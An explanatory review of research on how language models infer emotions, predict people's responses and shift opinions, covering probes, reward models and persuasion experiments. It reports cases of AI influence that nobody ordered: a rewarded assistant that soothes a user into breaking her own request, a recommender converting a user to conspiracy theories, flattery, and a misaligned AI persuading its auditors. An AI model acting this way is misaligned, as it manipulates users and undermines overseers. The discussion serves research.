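# How AI systems trained on human behaviour infer emotions, predict reactions and influence opinions

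## How a model trained on human behaviour comes to represent people

A large language model is a computer program that learns from text, most of it written by people, and produces new text in reply. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The text records what people felt, chose and argued, so a model that learns it well also learns a good deal about people. Researchers now use language models to infer moods from messages, stand in for survey respondents and argue with voters.

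These uses draw on three different abilities. Inference means working out a person's state, such as a feeling, belief or personality trait, from what they have written or done. Prediction means anticipating how a person or group will respond to a question, an offer or a piece of news. Influence means changing what someone thinks or does. A system that is good at inference may still be poor at prediction or influence.

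*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for doubt. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 played a game in which a persuader must talk a partner into one of three policy proposals by choosing which facts to disclose. The partner was at first a simple bot that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and always picked the proposal that best fitted its assigned values. When o3 could see what the bot knew and valued, it won 65% of games. When it had to find this out by asking, it won 6%, below the 10% that the researchers had set as chance, while human persuaders won 29%. When people playing out assigned values replaced the bot, o3 won 51% of the games in which it could not see those values, and human persuaders won 34%. However, the samples were small, and o3's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant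 only where the values were visible.

The o3 model dates from April 2025, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that its failure against the bot may reflect weak multi-step planning as much as a weak grasp of other minds. Even so, it was bad at finding out what its partner wanted but good at changing people's choices, so a high score on one of these abilities is poor evidence about another.

### Next-token prediction

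Training begins with next-token prediction. The model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The prediction error, called the loss, is −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. The loss is 0 bits for a probability of 100%, 1 bit for 50%, and 3.3 bits for 10%.

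That procedure rewards inference about people, although nothing in it refers to them. In an invented example, half the customers who write to a shop are angry and half are calm. At certain points in a message, an angry writer uses "unacceptable" nine times out of ten and "fine" once, and a calm writer does the reverse. A model that cannot distinguish the two groups can do no better than give each word a 50% probability, for a loss of 1 bit per word at those points. A model that can distinguish them gives 90% to the word that group uses more often. Its loss is 0.15 bits nine times out of ten and 3.32 bits once, so the average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. Inferring the writer's mood therefore reduces the loss by roughly half a bit for each such word.

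Nobody has to label the angry customers, because their earlier words are evidence of their mood. After one "unacceptable", the odds that the writer is angry are nine to one, and the next such word has an 82% chance of also being "unacceptable" (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). After two in a row, the odds are 81 to one and the chance is 89%. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* gives much the same explanation for why a text predictor would come to represent emotion, and also uses an angry and a satisfied customer as its example.

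The argument applies to more than mood. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes how a person's beliefs and desires lead to an intention to communicate, which then leads to words. A language model is trained only on the words, but what an author writes next depends on all three, so a model that partly infers them will predict the text better.

Andreas tested the idea on a toy encyclopedia. One third of its imaginary authors believed one set of statements, one third believed another set, and the rest believed both, even where they contradicted each other. He trained a small neural network on 10,000 short articles without author labels. A simple classifier could then identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's hidden state (the list of numbers the network computes while processing a text). When he set the initial hidden state to the average for the first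 type, the network wrote statements consistent with that type 89% of the time. The network had no coherent beliefs of its own, since it would write as any of the three types, but it represented which type of author had written the article it was continuing.

An older result from real text supports the same conclusion. Andreas recounts that in 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings, and found a single unit that predicted whether a rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy.

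In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on data from processes with hidden states. Inside the networks, they found a running estimate of which hidden state the process was in, including information about the future beyond the next token. However, *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that for some data a model can predict the next token without forming any such compact summary. Next-token prediction therefore pushes models towards representing the writer but doesn't guarantee it, so how much a given model represents needs to be tested.

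A bolder hypothesis, still unconfirmed, is that models learn to simulate whole characters, or personas, from their training text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the set of traits, values and stylistic habits that persist across one speaker's documents. Several researchers have proposed the hypothesis because inferring a speaker's persona should make that speaker's text easier to predict.

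### Other records of behaviour

Psychologists have recorded people's choices in experiments for decades, and these records are easy to turn into text. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a collection of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. One transcript describes a task in which the participant presses E if a word exists and R if it does not. The participant pressed R for "bunkpunk", E for "bloodshed" and, wrongly, R for "seaplane". To predict this participant's responses well, a model has to predict the mistakes too.

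Survey experiments supply another large share of the data. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests for models, uses records of economic games played by tens of thousands of people and a personality survey with around a million respondents. Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see, learn from clicks and viewing time.

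*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a model trained on the broadest mixture of data so far, consisting of questionnaires, essays, online posts and experiments. Its training separates inference, in which the model estimates a person's score on a trait such as anxiety, from prediction, in which it fills in answers that the researchers had withheld. Individual responses to experiments are seldom public, so some of the training data comes from virtual respondents, whose answers Ye and colleagues generated to match the published averages and spread.

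*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) examines whether training on human choices teaches a model about the task or only that people tend to repeat themselves. The fourteen models it studies were trained on 10.7 million choices from the 160 experiments in Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. Training improved predictions of human responses; for one very small model, the average prediction loss fell from about 1.05 bits per response to 0.76. When the researchers blanked out what participants had seen and what feedback they had received, but left the sequence of choices intact, the models lost 75.7% of what they had gained from training, so the sequence alone cannot explain their accuracy. On kinds of experiment absent from the training data, only three of the fourteen beat the best model without such training.

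### Post-training and reward models

A base model, which has been trained only to predict the next token, continues documents. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through several procedures, together called post-training. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), these may include further training on curated conversations, training against a written specification of how the assistant should behave, and reinforcement learning from reward models.

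A reward model learns from people's ratings of replies. Typically raters see two replies to the same message and mark the better one. The reward model gives each reply a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores until they match the raters' choices, usually through the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If reply A scores one point higher than the other reply, raters should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores three points higher, 95% of the time. Developers then adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring replies more often. The reward model therefore predicts one narrow kind of human behaviour, which is approval of replies.

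Post-training usually makes a model worse at predicting people in general. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) points out that post-training data favour helpful, polished replies that raters like, a far narrower range than the web. Binz and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions on Psych-201 and found the post-trained ones worse at predicting human responses in almost every pairing. The average loss was small, 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason step by step. But in the Qwen family it has grown with newer models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving. The cause seems to be what developers train for, because Centaur, a model whose further training consisted of human choices, got better at predicting people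 even in experiments outside its training data.

### What a predictor lacks

The ability to predict people does not give a model an aim to influence them. During next-token prediction, the text already exists, so the model's output cannot change the next word or affect a reader, and training rewards only accuracy. Andreas points out that a language model's training involves no goal beyond predicting the next word. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) leaves open whether the finished network might still have some agency of its own, apart from the characters it simulates.

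Something has to supply the aim, and the simplest source is an instruction. When someone tells a model to argue for a higher minimum wage, it produces what a person arguing for it would probably write, and the aim belongs to whoever gave the instruction.

The other source is a reward that depends on how people react. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn, a language model instructed to persuade drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted shift. For a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the effect on opinions from about 6 to about 9 points on a 100-point scale. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to imitate some 9,000 of the most persuasive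 earlier conversations, but this gave no reliable gain. A reward for users' approval also depends on reactions, and it can favour influence that no developer intended.

### How researchers measure influence

If people change their answers after talking to a chatbot, the chatbot may not be the reason. Some would have changed them anyway, because they thought about the question for longer or read the scale differently the second time. Experimenters therefore randomly assign participants to a treatment group, which talks to a model that tries to persuade them, or a control group, which does not. In many experiments, the control group also talks to a model, but about an unrelated subject, so that the groups differ in the argument they hear rather than in whether they talked to a model.

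Hackenburg and colleagues asked UK adults to rate their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 at the start and end of each study. They define the persuasive effect as the difference between the treatment and control groups' average opinions at the end. If both groups start at 50, and the treatment group ends at 62 and the control group at 52, the effect is 10 points, not 12. Uneven dropout can make randomly assigned groups less comparable. In these studies, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment, so the researchers repeated the analysis assuming that those people had not changed their minds. The main results held.

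Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, compares a 10-point shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and walking out lukewarm about it, still preferring wine. The 10 points are an average, so everyone may have moved by 10 points, or one person in five by 50 and the others not at all.

Comparing studies that use different scales requires a common unit, so many studies report effects in standard deviations, dividing the difference between groups by the typical spread of answers. With a spread of 25 points, a 10-point effect is 0.4 standard deviations. The result therefore depends on the spread as well as the difference. Ye and colleagues describe how, when language models stand in for participants, the simulated answers vary too little, which makes the divisor too small and the standardised effect far too large.

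Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collect the data, so that they cannot pick the most flattering comparison afterwards. Moore and colleagues had preregistered the prediction that o3 would beat chance against the bot with hidden values, so they had to report that it did not.

### Persuasion and manipulation

None of these measurements shows how people came to change their minds. Simon makes the usual distinction between persuasion, which offers people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) emphasises awareness, describing manipulation as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding.

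Researchers disagree on how manipulation relates to persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion that deliberately circumvents a person's capacity to reason. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes the two as overlapping but not equivalent. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) lists typical features of manipulation, including a hidden objective, the exploitation of weaknesses and tailoring to the individual, but does not require all of them.

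The game that o3 played shows why such definitions are hard to apply. The persuader wants proposal A, the partner starts out preferring C, and a fully informed partner would choose B. To win, the persuader discloses two well-chosen facts and withholds the rest. Every statement can be true, and the partner can inspect every reason it is given, yet it ends up with a proposal it would have rejected had it known everything. This looks like persuasion by Simon's test but much worse by a test that demands transparency, though most advertising and courtroom speeches would fail that second test.

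Arguing from facts raises a similar difficulty, even though it is the standard example of honest persuasion. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, a fact-checking model rated 19% of the claims as inaccurate. Listeners could check a false claim, but few will during a nine-minute chat. Whether a false claim counts as deception may also depend on intent, which is hard to establish for a person and harder for a language model.

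Some evaluations do not separate persuasion from manipulation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts any significant shift of opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation", and lists success rates between 82% and 99% for six models. Those rates would be the same whether the shifts came from sound argument or deceit. Telling the two apart requires evidence of what the model claimed, whether it was true, and what the listener knew about the purpose of the conversation.

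## Four views of what this ability amounts to

People who study or build these systems draw very different conclusions from what models learn about people. Some expect machines that can out-argue anyone. Others think that arguing well isn't the hard part of changing minds, that models capture only averages, or that the danger lies in systems that learn to please their users. These writers are not always answering one another, since some wrote about elections and others about survey research, face-reading software or recommender systems. Several of their positions are compatible.

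### Prediction as a route to persuasion

On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on X that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to very strange outcomes. He gave no reasons in the post, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces, but the way models learn suggests some.

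A developer can use a model's predictions of people's reactions to choose what the model says, as in the earlier experiment where a reward model picked the most promising of a dozen or more drafts at every turn. No human canvasser can do that, or learn from tens of thousands of other people's conversations. Persuasion also demands less of a system than general intelligence does. It needs only words, which language models handle best, and not a laboratory or a plan lasting months. And nothing suggests that the best human persuaders are close to the limit of how persuasive words can be. If all this is true, machines could become better than people at persuasion while remaining worse at other things, much as a chess computer beat the world champion in 1997 but could do little else.

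Predicting reactions helps a system choose persuasive messages less than it seems to. Suppose a system drafts twelve replies that would each shift a listener by 5 points, and its estimates of the shift have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest estimate will, on average, be almost 10 points, but that reply will still shift the listener by only 5, because the system has picked the draft whose effect it overestimated most. Searching through drafts helps only to the extent that the system can predict which ones are better. However, Altman's forecast could come true without the system knowing much about the individual listener, since words that move most people would be enough.

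In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders they tested. One possibility they consider is that influence flows to whoever can best obtain and deploy the strongest systems, probably the corporations, campaigns and states that already spend heavily on public opinion. They could use AI to replace their professional persuaders instead of just assisting them.

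Equal access would not remove the problem, because the models' suppliers could then gain influence. If both campaigns in a referendum rented the same model, its developer could tilt the contest by training it to argue well for one side and to decline to argue for the other. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention a third beneficiary, an AI system whose aims differ from those of its overseers, which could try to persuade the people who audit it.

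They acknowledge that the same ability might instead spread influence more widely. Cheap advocacy could help a small charity compete with a rich opponent, and conversations full of information might leave citizens knowing more. Whether they do depends on what the conversations replace, since much existing political advocacy is also selective or misleading.

### The limits of attention and settled opinion

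Simon accepts that models can persuade people cheaply but doubts that this will change much. In his September 2026 essay, he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that it is harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to change a view they already hold.

The argument is partly arithmetical. Suppose a chatbot moves people by 10 points if they finish a conversation with it, and one targeted voter in fifty does. The average shift among targeted voters is 0.2 points. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness raises that to 0.4, whereas getting one voter in ten to finish the conversation raises it to 1. A campaign that few people listen to therefore gains little from better arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that exposure varies far more across digital content than persuasiveness per exposure does, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion.

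*Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* makes the economist's version of the objection, which is that generative AI lowers costs for bad actors but gives them no new capabilities. Even the savings may be modest once a campaign has paid to reach its audience. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with language models, compared with $100 with traditional methods.

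Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, explains why persuasion experiments might mislead. Participants volunteer their attention by signing up for long conversations. Their willingness to take part suggests that they don't hold their beliefs very strongly, and they treat the AI as a trusted source by default. Tadepalli calls this "easy-mode persuasion" and contrasts it with canvassing, where the canvasser must first get people to listen. His claim covers only direct communication of information and opinions, and not, for example, an AI that controls what a platform recommends.

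In *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), Simon and Sacha Altay point out that many people acquire a party loyalty early in life, and that it shapes how they judge political information later. People also give their own beliefs and experience more weight than what others tell them. In an opinion piece, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon adds that people already find reasons to discount politicians and news outlets they dislike, and will probably do the same with language models. He expects the danger to democracy to come instead from governments, platforms and the press using AI carelessly, which could erode trust in all of them.

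Much of this scepticism draws on the work of Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the French research organisation CNRS who wrote *Not Born Yesterday*. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, he argues that communication lasts only if both sides gain from it on average. If listening did more harm than good, listeners would evolve to stop, just as animals in caves can lose their sight. Chimpanzees, which have little reason to trust one another, generally ignore a person who points to help them find something. Humans depend on what others tell them for almost everything. Mercier concludes that they must also have evolved ways to separate good information from bad, because otherwise listening would have harmed them more than it helped.

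Mercier (2017), in *How Gullible Are We?*, describes several of the mechanisms he calls "open vigilance". People check a message against their background beliefs and adjust their trust to the source's competence and goodwill. On this view, people who hold false beliefs are more often stubborn than credulous. Most people who refuse vaccines, for instance, have heard the accurate information and rejected it.

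One objection is that these mechanisms evolved among people who knew one another. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, compares information to food. The appetite that served hunter-gatherers well serves people badly now that thousands of food scientists have perfected snacks. Mercier agrees that there is a mismatch but thinks it mostly makes people too closed to information. He thinks that when strangers bombard people with claims and they cannot argue back, it is sensible for them to ignore whatever conflicts with what they believe.

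A chatbot, however, lets people argue back. Mercier holds that good arguments produce the most dramatic changes of mind, and that people are mostly rational when they talk with colleagues, friends and family. His theory therefore gives no reason to expect a well-informed chatbot to fail to persuade someone who has agreed to talk to it. But the theory should rule out people accepting bad arguments as readily as good ones. Hackenburg and colleagues report that participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, which seems to conflict with this. Vigilance may fail when claims arrive faster than anyone can check them, but that would be a serious limit on it.

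### Averages instead of individuals

Other critics question whether models hold any real knowledge of people. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025), Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson argue against simulated respondents, which are models prompted to answer a survey as a person of a given description would. They point out that the people who write the web text used in training seldom state who they are, and that text mentioning a group may well come from an outsider. A model asked to answer as a blind person may therefore give the answers that sighted people imagine. Training also rewards likely text, so the answers tend to cluster around the most common opinion and make the group look more uniform than it is.

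A model could avoid both faults and still be unable to tell individuals apart. Suppose 70 of 100 people of the same age, occupation and region favour a new tax. A model given only that description can do no better than assign each person a 70% chance of being in favour. If it always returns the likelier answer, it is right about 70 people, but its simulated survey shows unanimous support. If it answers "in favour" at random 70% of the time, the survey total is right, but the model matches only 58% of the individuals on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that the model can predict any particular person's opinion.

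*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, challenged the common belief that a person's face reveals their emotion. Angry people do not always scowl, and people also scowl when they are concentrating. The outward signs of a feeling vary between people, situations and cultures, and one sign can accompany many feelings. Software that detects a scowl therefore has to use the situation to infer whether the person is angry. In Barrett's broader theory, an emotion such as anger has no fixed pattern in the body for a machine to detect, because the brain constructs each instance from sensation, past experience and context.

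Her objection concerned faces, whereas writers can say that they are angry. But many people write politely while furious, or use strong language out of habit. The earlier example assumed that angry and calm customers used sharply different words, so knowing the writer's mood saved about half a bit per telling word. If the angry customers used "unacceptable" 55% of the time and the calm ones 45%, the saving would fall below a hundredth of a bit. The model would gain almost nothing from learning the distinction, and would need a very long message to apply it.

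Barrett's argument allows for inferring emotion from context, and a person who talks to a chatbot for months gives it a great deal of context. The argument also applies to how researchers check a model's answers. If observers label messages by emotion, a model that matches their labels has learned to predict observers' judgements, which may differ from what the writers felt.

### Influence that nobody ordered

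Altman, Simon and Tadepalli mostly discuss deliberate persuasion, in which somebody wants a listener to adopt a particular opinion. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe how influence might arise without anyone intending it in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Developers usually train AI systems to satisfy preferences as though those preferences were fixed, but preferences change, and the system's own actions may change them. A system rewarded for satisfying users can therefore succeed either by giving them what they want or by changing their preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

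In one example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries about her health leads to higher satisfaction than continually encouraging her to eat well. When she later asks for fast food, it soothes her and orders the food. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made her original request.

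To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a system that acts step by step to collect reward. They add a variable, θ, for the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges what happens. If the person scores each step in his or her state at the time, the system maximises the expected value of

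R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R_θ₂(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Here s is the state of the world, a is the system's action and R is the reward. The system's action at one step can alter θ at the next, so it can affect the standard the person will use to judge its later actions.

In a second, numerical example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and the system loses 100 points if it shows him one. But exposure turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who values each later one at 100 points. If leaving him alone scores zero, exposure is worse over one step, equal over two, and better over ten, when it earns −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 points. The best strategy over ten steps is therefore to convert Bob at once and keep showing him conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues consider this a fair description of what recommender systems optimise when they use reinforcement learning, because clicks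 record the user's judgement at the moment of clicking.

One remedy, scoring everything by the person's original preferences, would preserve those preferences whatever they were. If Bob arrived as a conspiracy theorist, the system would try to keep him one. A therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought, might encourage those patterns even if he would have come to question them. Planning over a shorter period weakens the incentive to change Bob's preferences, as the single-step case shows, but can create other incentives to influence people. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an AI system should aim for when preferences change. Each one either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many settings the best action is to do nothing.

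The argument is about what training rewards, and does not establish that a real system has learned the rewarded strategy. The result for Bob also depends on the numbers chosen for him. A chatbot trained on ratings of single replies is rewarded much less for slowly changing its users than a system trained on months of their behaviour. But it can still learn to agree with users and flatter them, since people may reward both immediately.

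Altman described a related danger two years after his post, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). He said that if the whole world talks to one model, and the model keeps learning from the world, it might subtly convince everyone of something with "no intention". He found this scarier than either malicious use or an AI that deliberately seizes power. The model would not need to be rewarded for changing people, because even a slight slant would be enough if it reached every user. His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he found people pretty hard to persuade.

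The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) reinterprets the original forecast in a similar way. It attributes chatbots' power to their constant availability, personal tone and near-constant agreement, which can make lonely or vulnerable users attached to them. The article treats lawsuits and reports of delusion as proof that Altman was right. This is a very broad use of "persuasion", since a user may become attached to a chatbot that never tries to change an opinion. But the article does draw attention to this attachment, which the debate about elections leaves out.

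In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) connects this concern to Mercier's argument, suggesting that making a model useful may give it characteristics that people's vigilance fails to detect, even when nobody intends to deceive and the content is accurate. Fluency and patience may be examples, because they are some evidence of competence or goodwill in a person, but a model can have both regardless of the quality of its advice. Mercier's theory implies that people would learn to distrust a source that kept misleading them, but they would first have to notice that it was doing so.

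### Where the views agree and where they part

These views conflict much less than they seem to, because they make separate claims. Simon can be right that campaigns will struggle to get people to listen, even if models argue better than any human once people do. Hackenburg and colleagues report that models have this advantage in conversation, but they also list attention, access to platforms and settled attitudes as barriers to using it.

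AI systems could have considerable influence even if they read individuals poorly. In the persuasion game described earlier, o3 was poor at discovering what its partner wanted but still changed people's choices. An advocate with enough facts may not need to know the audience, and a system that learns to please users needs only information about what they tend to reward. So someone could accept Barrett's objection as well as Altman's forecast and Carroll's warning.

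The sharper disagreement is about attention. Simon and Tadepalli treat it as the scarce resource, which is reasonable for a campaign that has to interrupt people. But hundreds of millions of people open a chatbot every week by choice, many of them for advice, so any influence in those conversations doesn't depend on first getting their attention. It is harder to say whether their existing opinions would still protect them, because a user who asks for advice may not have formed an opinion yet.

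That leaves five questions on which evidence could change someone's mind:

1. Do models read individuals, or only the type of person they seem to be dealing with? A fair test compares a model's accuracy about one person with what it could achieve from that person's age, sex and politics alone. For feelings, it also needs a better standard than the guesses of onlookers.

2. Do models out-persuade people? The answer depends on which people, since a paid stranger typing on a screen is a weaker rival than a champion debater, and perhaps than a trusted friend. It also depends on how long the change lasts.

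3. Why do they persuade, when they do? If the advantage comes from knowledge of the listener, limits on personal data would reduce it. If it comes from the sheer number of claims, those limits would achieve little, and the accuracy of the claims would matter more.

4. Does the effect carry over to ordinary life? Simon and Tadepalli expect most of it to vanish. An election without a visible effect would support them, though rival campaigns using equally good systems could also cancel each other out.

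5. Does influence arise without anyone ordering it? Carroll's argument predicts that it can, wherever a system's reward depends on how people react. The clearest evidence would be a model that changes its users in a direction no one requested, and does so more after training on their approval or engagement than before.

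## Can models tell what a person feels and believes?

Language models are good at naming the emotion that a piece of writing conveys. The writer may not have felt that emotion, though, and in most studies the researchers never ask. When testing whether models can infer beliefs, researchers usually avoid this problem by using invented stories, in which the plot determines what each character believes.

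### Classifiers trained on labelled text

The traditional method is to have people label thousands of texts with emotions and then train a program, called a classifier, to reproduce the labels. GoEmotions, a widely used collection from 2020, consists of Reddit comments that readers labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral".

A simple classifier gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message. It then converts the total into a probability, using the same formula that reward models apply to the difference between two scores. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels. Suppose the total for anger starts at −1 and "unacceptable" adds 2. If no other word in the message affects the total, the message scores 1, which gives a 73% probability of anger.

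Adding up scores for single words fails on a sentence such as "I'm not angry". Classifiers that also weigh phrases can learn that "not angry" means something different, and with enough labelled examples they do very well on simple distinctions. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) cites one that used the 500,000 most frequent phrases of up to five words and distinguished positive from negative Yelp reviews with almost 96% accuracy.

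Reviews are an unusually easy case because their writers mean to convey an opinion and label it themselves with a star rating. Few other texts come with the writer's own label, so most emotion datasets rely on readers to label the text.

### The sentiment neuron

Radford and his colleagues at OpenAI trained a network on unlabelled Amazon reviews and found that a single unit in it tracked sentiment. The network had 4,096 units, each a number that was updated with every byte of text it processed. Its only task during about a month of training was to predict the next byte, which in English is usually one character.

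They tested the finished network on film reviews from IMDB. A simple cut-off on that one unit classified reviews as positive or negative with 92.3% accuracy, and a classifier that used all 4,096 units reached only 92.9%, so the unit carried nearly everything the network had learned about sentiment. A strong phrase-counting classifier trained on labels had scored 91.9%, and the best system of the time had scored 94.1%.

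Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit's value while the network generated new reviews. The network wrote praise when the value was positive and complaints, with an occasional positive sentence, when it was negative. The unit therefore affected what the network wrote, as one would expect if it helped predict the next character.

The result was narrower than the name "sentiment neuron" suggests. The researchers chose Amazon reviews because they resembled the texts in the tests. On Yelp reviews, which discuss topics such as hospitality and location, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, and using all the rest raised it by little more than one percentage point. The unit also distinguished only positive from negative sentiment. A furious customer and a mildly disappointed one may both leave one star, but they feel different things and will probably respond differently to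 an apology.

### How a probe works

Later models spread information about emotion over many units, so researchers look for patterns across the whole hidden state. They do this with a probe, a small classifier whose input is the model's hidden state instead of the text. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect texts with labels, such as "anger" or "joy".

2. Run each text through the language model without changing the model, and save the hidden state *h* at a chosen layer. Some researchers take the state at the last token, and others average over all tokens.

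3. Train the probe on most of the saved states. A linear probe learns a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* for each emotion, and calculates a score *s* = *w* · *h* + *b*. It then converts the scores into probabilities, with P(anger) = e^(s_anger) divided by the sum of e^s over all the emotions.

4. Test the probe on the texts left out of training, and compare its accuracy with guessing. With seven equally common labels, guessing gets 14% right.

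If the probe labels 80% of the texts correctly, the hidden state contains information that distinguishes those labels in those texts. That information may not be about emotion. If most of the sad texts mention funerals, a probe that detects funerals will score well. Testing the probe on texts from a different source can reveal this problem.

A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model uses the information. Researchers test this by steering, which means changing the hidden state during processing. For example, they add a multiple of the direction associated with anger and check whether the output becomes angrier. Steering cannot correct wrong labels in the probe's training data, which the probe will learn to reproduce.

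In a 2026 study of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic trained a probe to detect a character's underlying emotion even when the character was hiding it or talking about something else. The training dialogues were specially written and covered 15 emotions, so guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. On dialogues left out of training, the probe was right 76% of the time when the character hid the emotion and 83% when the character was discussing other people. But when the researchers ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. They concluded that it may have learned quirks of the dialogues.

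### Emotion in the hidden states of language models

In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) trained probes on seven open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They built a dataset of about 400,000 short English texts, sorted into anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral. Some were Reddit comments, some were neutral comments that a language model had rewritten to add an emotion, and the rest came entirely from a language model.

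The best probe, on the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, identified the emotion label 80.6% of the time, only slightly more often than the same model did when asked to name the emotion (78.7%). On the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the probe was right 71.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% when the model was asked directly. A small model can therefore contain information about emotion that does not appear in its answers.

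Information about emotion appears early in processing. Before the first layer, the probes did no better than guessing. A quarter of the way through the layers, they were 64% accurate on one model and 74% on another. Accuracy peaked halfway through one model and three-quarters of the way through the other, then fell slightly. Zhang and Zhong suggest that the last layers specialise in choosing the next token, which may make the emotion less distinct.

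The researchers also tested how long the emotion of a user's message remains detectable. Two models wrote replies of up to 512 tokens, and the researchers used a new probe to try to identify the emotion of the original message from the hidden state at various points in the reply. The probe could still identify it hundreds of tokens later. Anger and fear remained detectable longest, whereas joy and surprise faded quickly.

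This is weaker evidence of memory than it seems, because a model that answers a frightened person may keep reassuring them for several paragraphs, and the probe could infer the fear from the reassurance. Comparing the probe with a classifier given only the reply's text would show how much information the hidden state adds.

A more serious problem is that all the labels came from another model in the Qwen family, Qwen3-32B, so the 80.6% measures agreement with that model, including its mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-32B labelled the message "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" as "sadness". Zhang and Zhong acknowledge the circularity.

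In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) examined whether models represent emotions in the same way across different kinds of text. They started with neutral sentences that a language model had rewritten to express different emotions, so the versions differed mainly in emotion. They ran these through Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral, then applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the models' hidden states. Each hidden state contains thousands of numbers, but a few dozen directions captured the emotional differences.

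The most important direction in Llama ran roughly from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. Others resembled a sense of control, the tendency to approach or avoid something, and arousal, or how intense the emotion is. Psychologists have long used similar dimensions to describe human emotion. Radford's network concentrated the information in one place, but in Llama, an average of 75% of the units in a layer could separate one of six basic emotions from the others with high accuracy.

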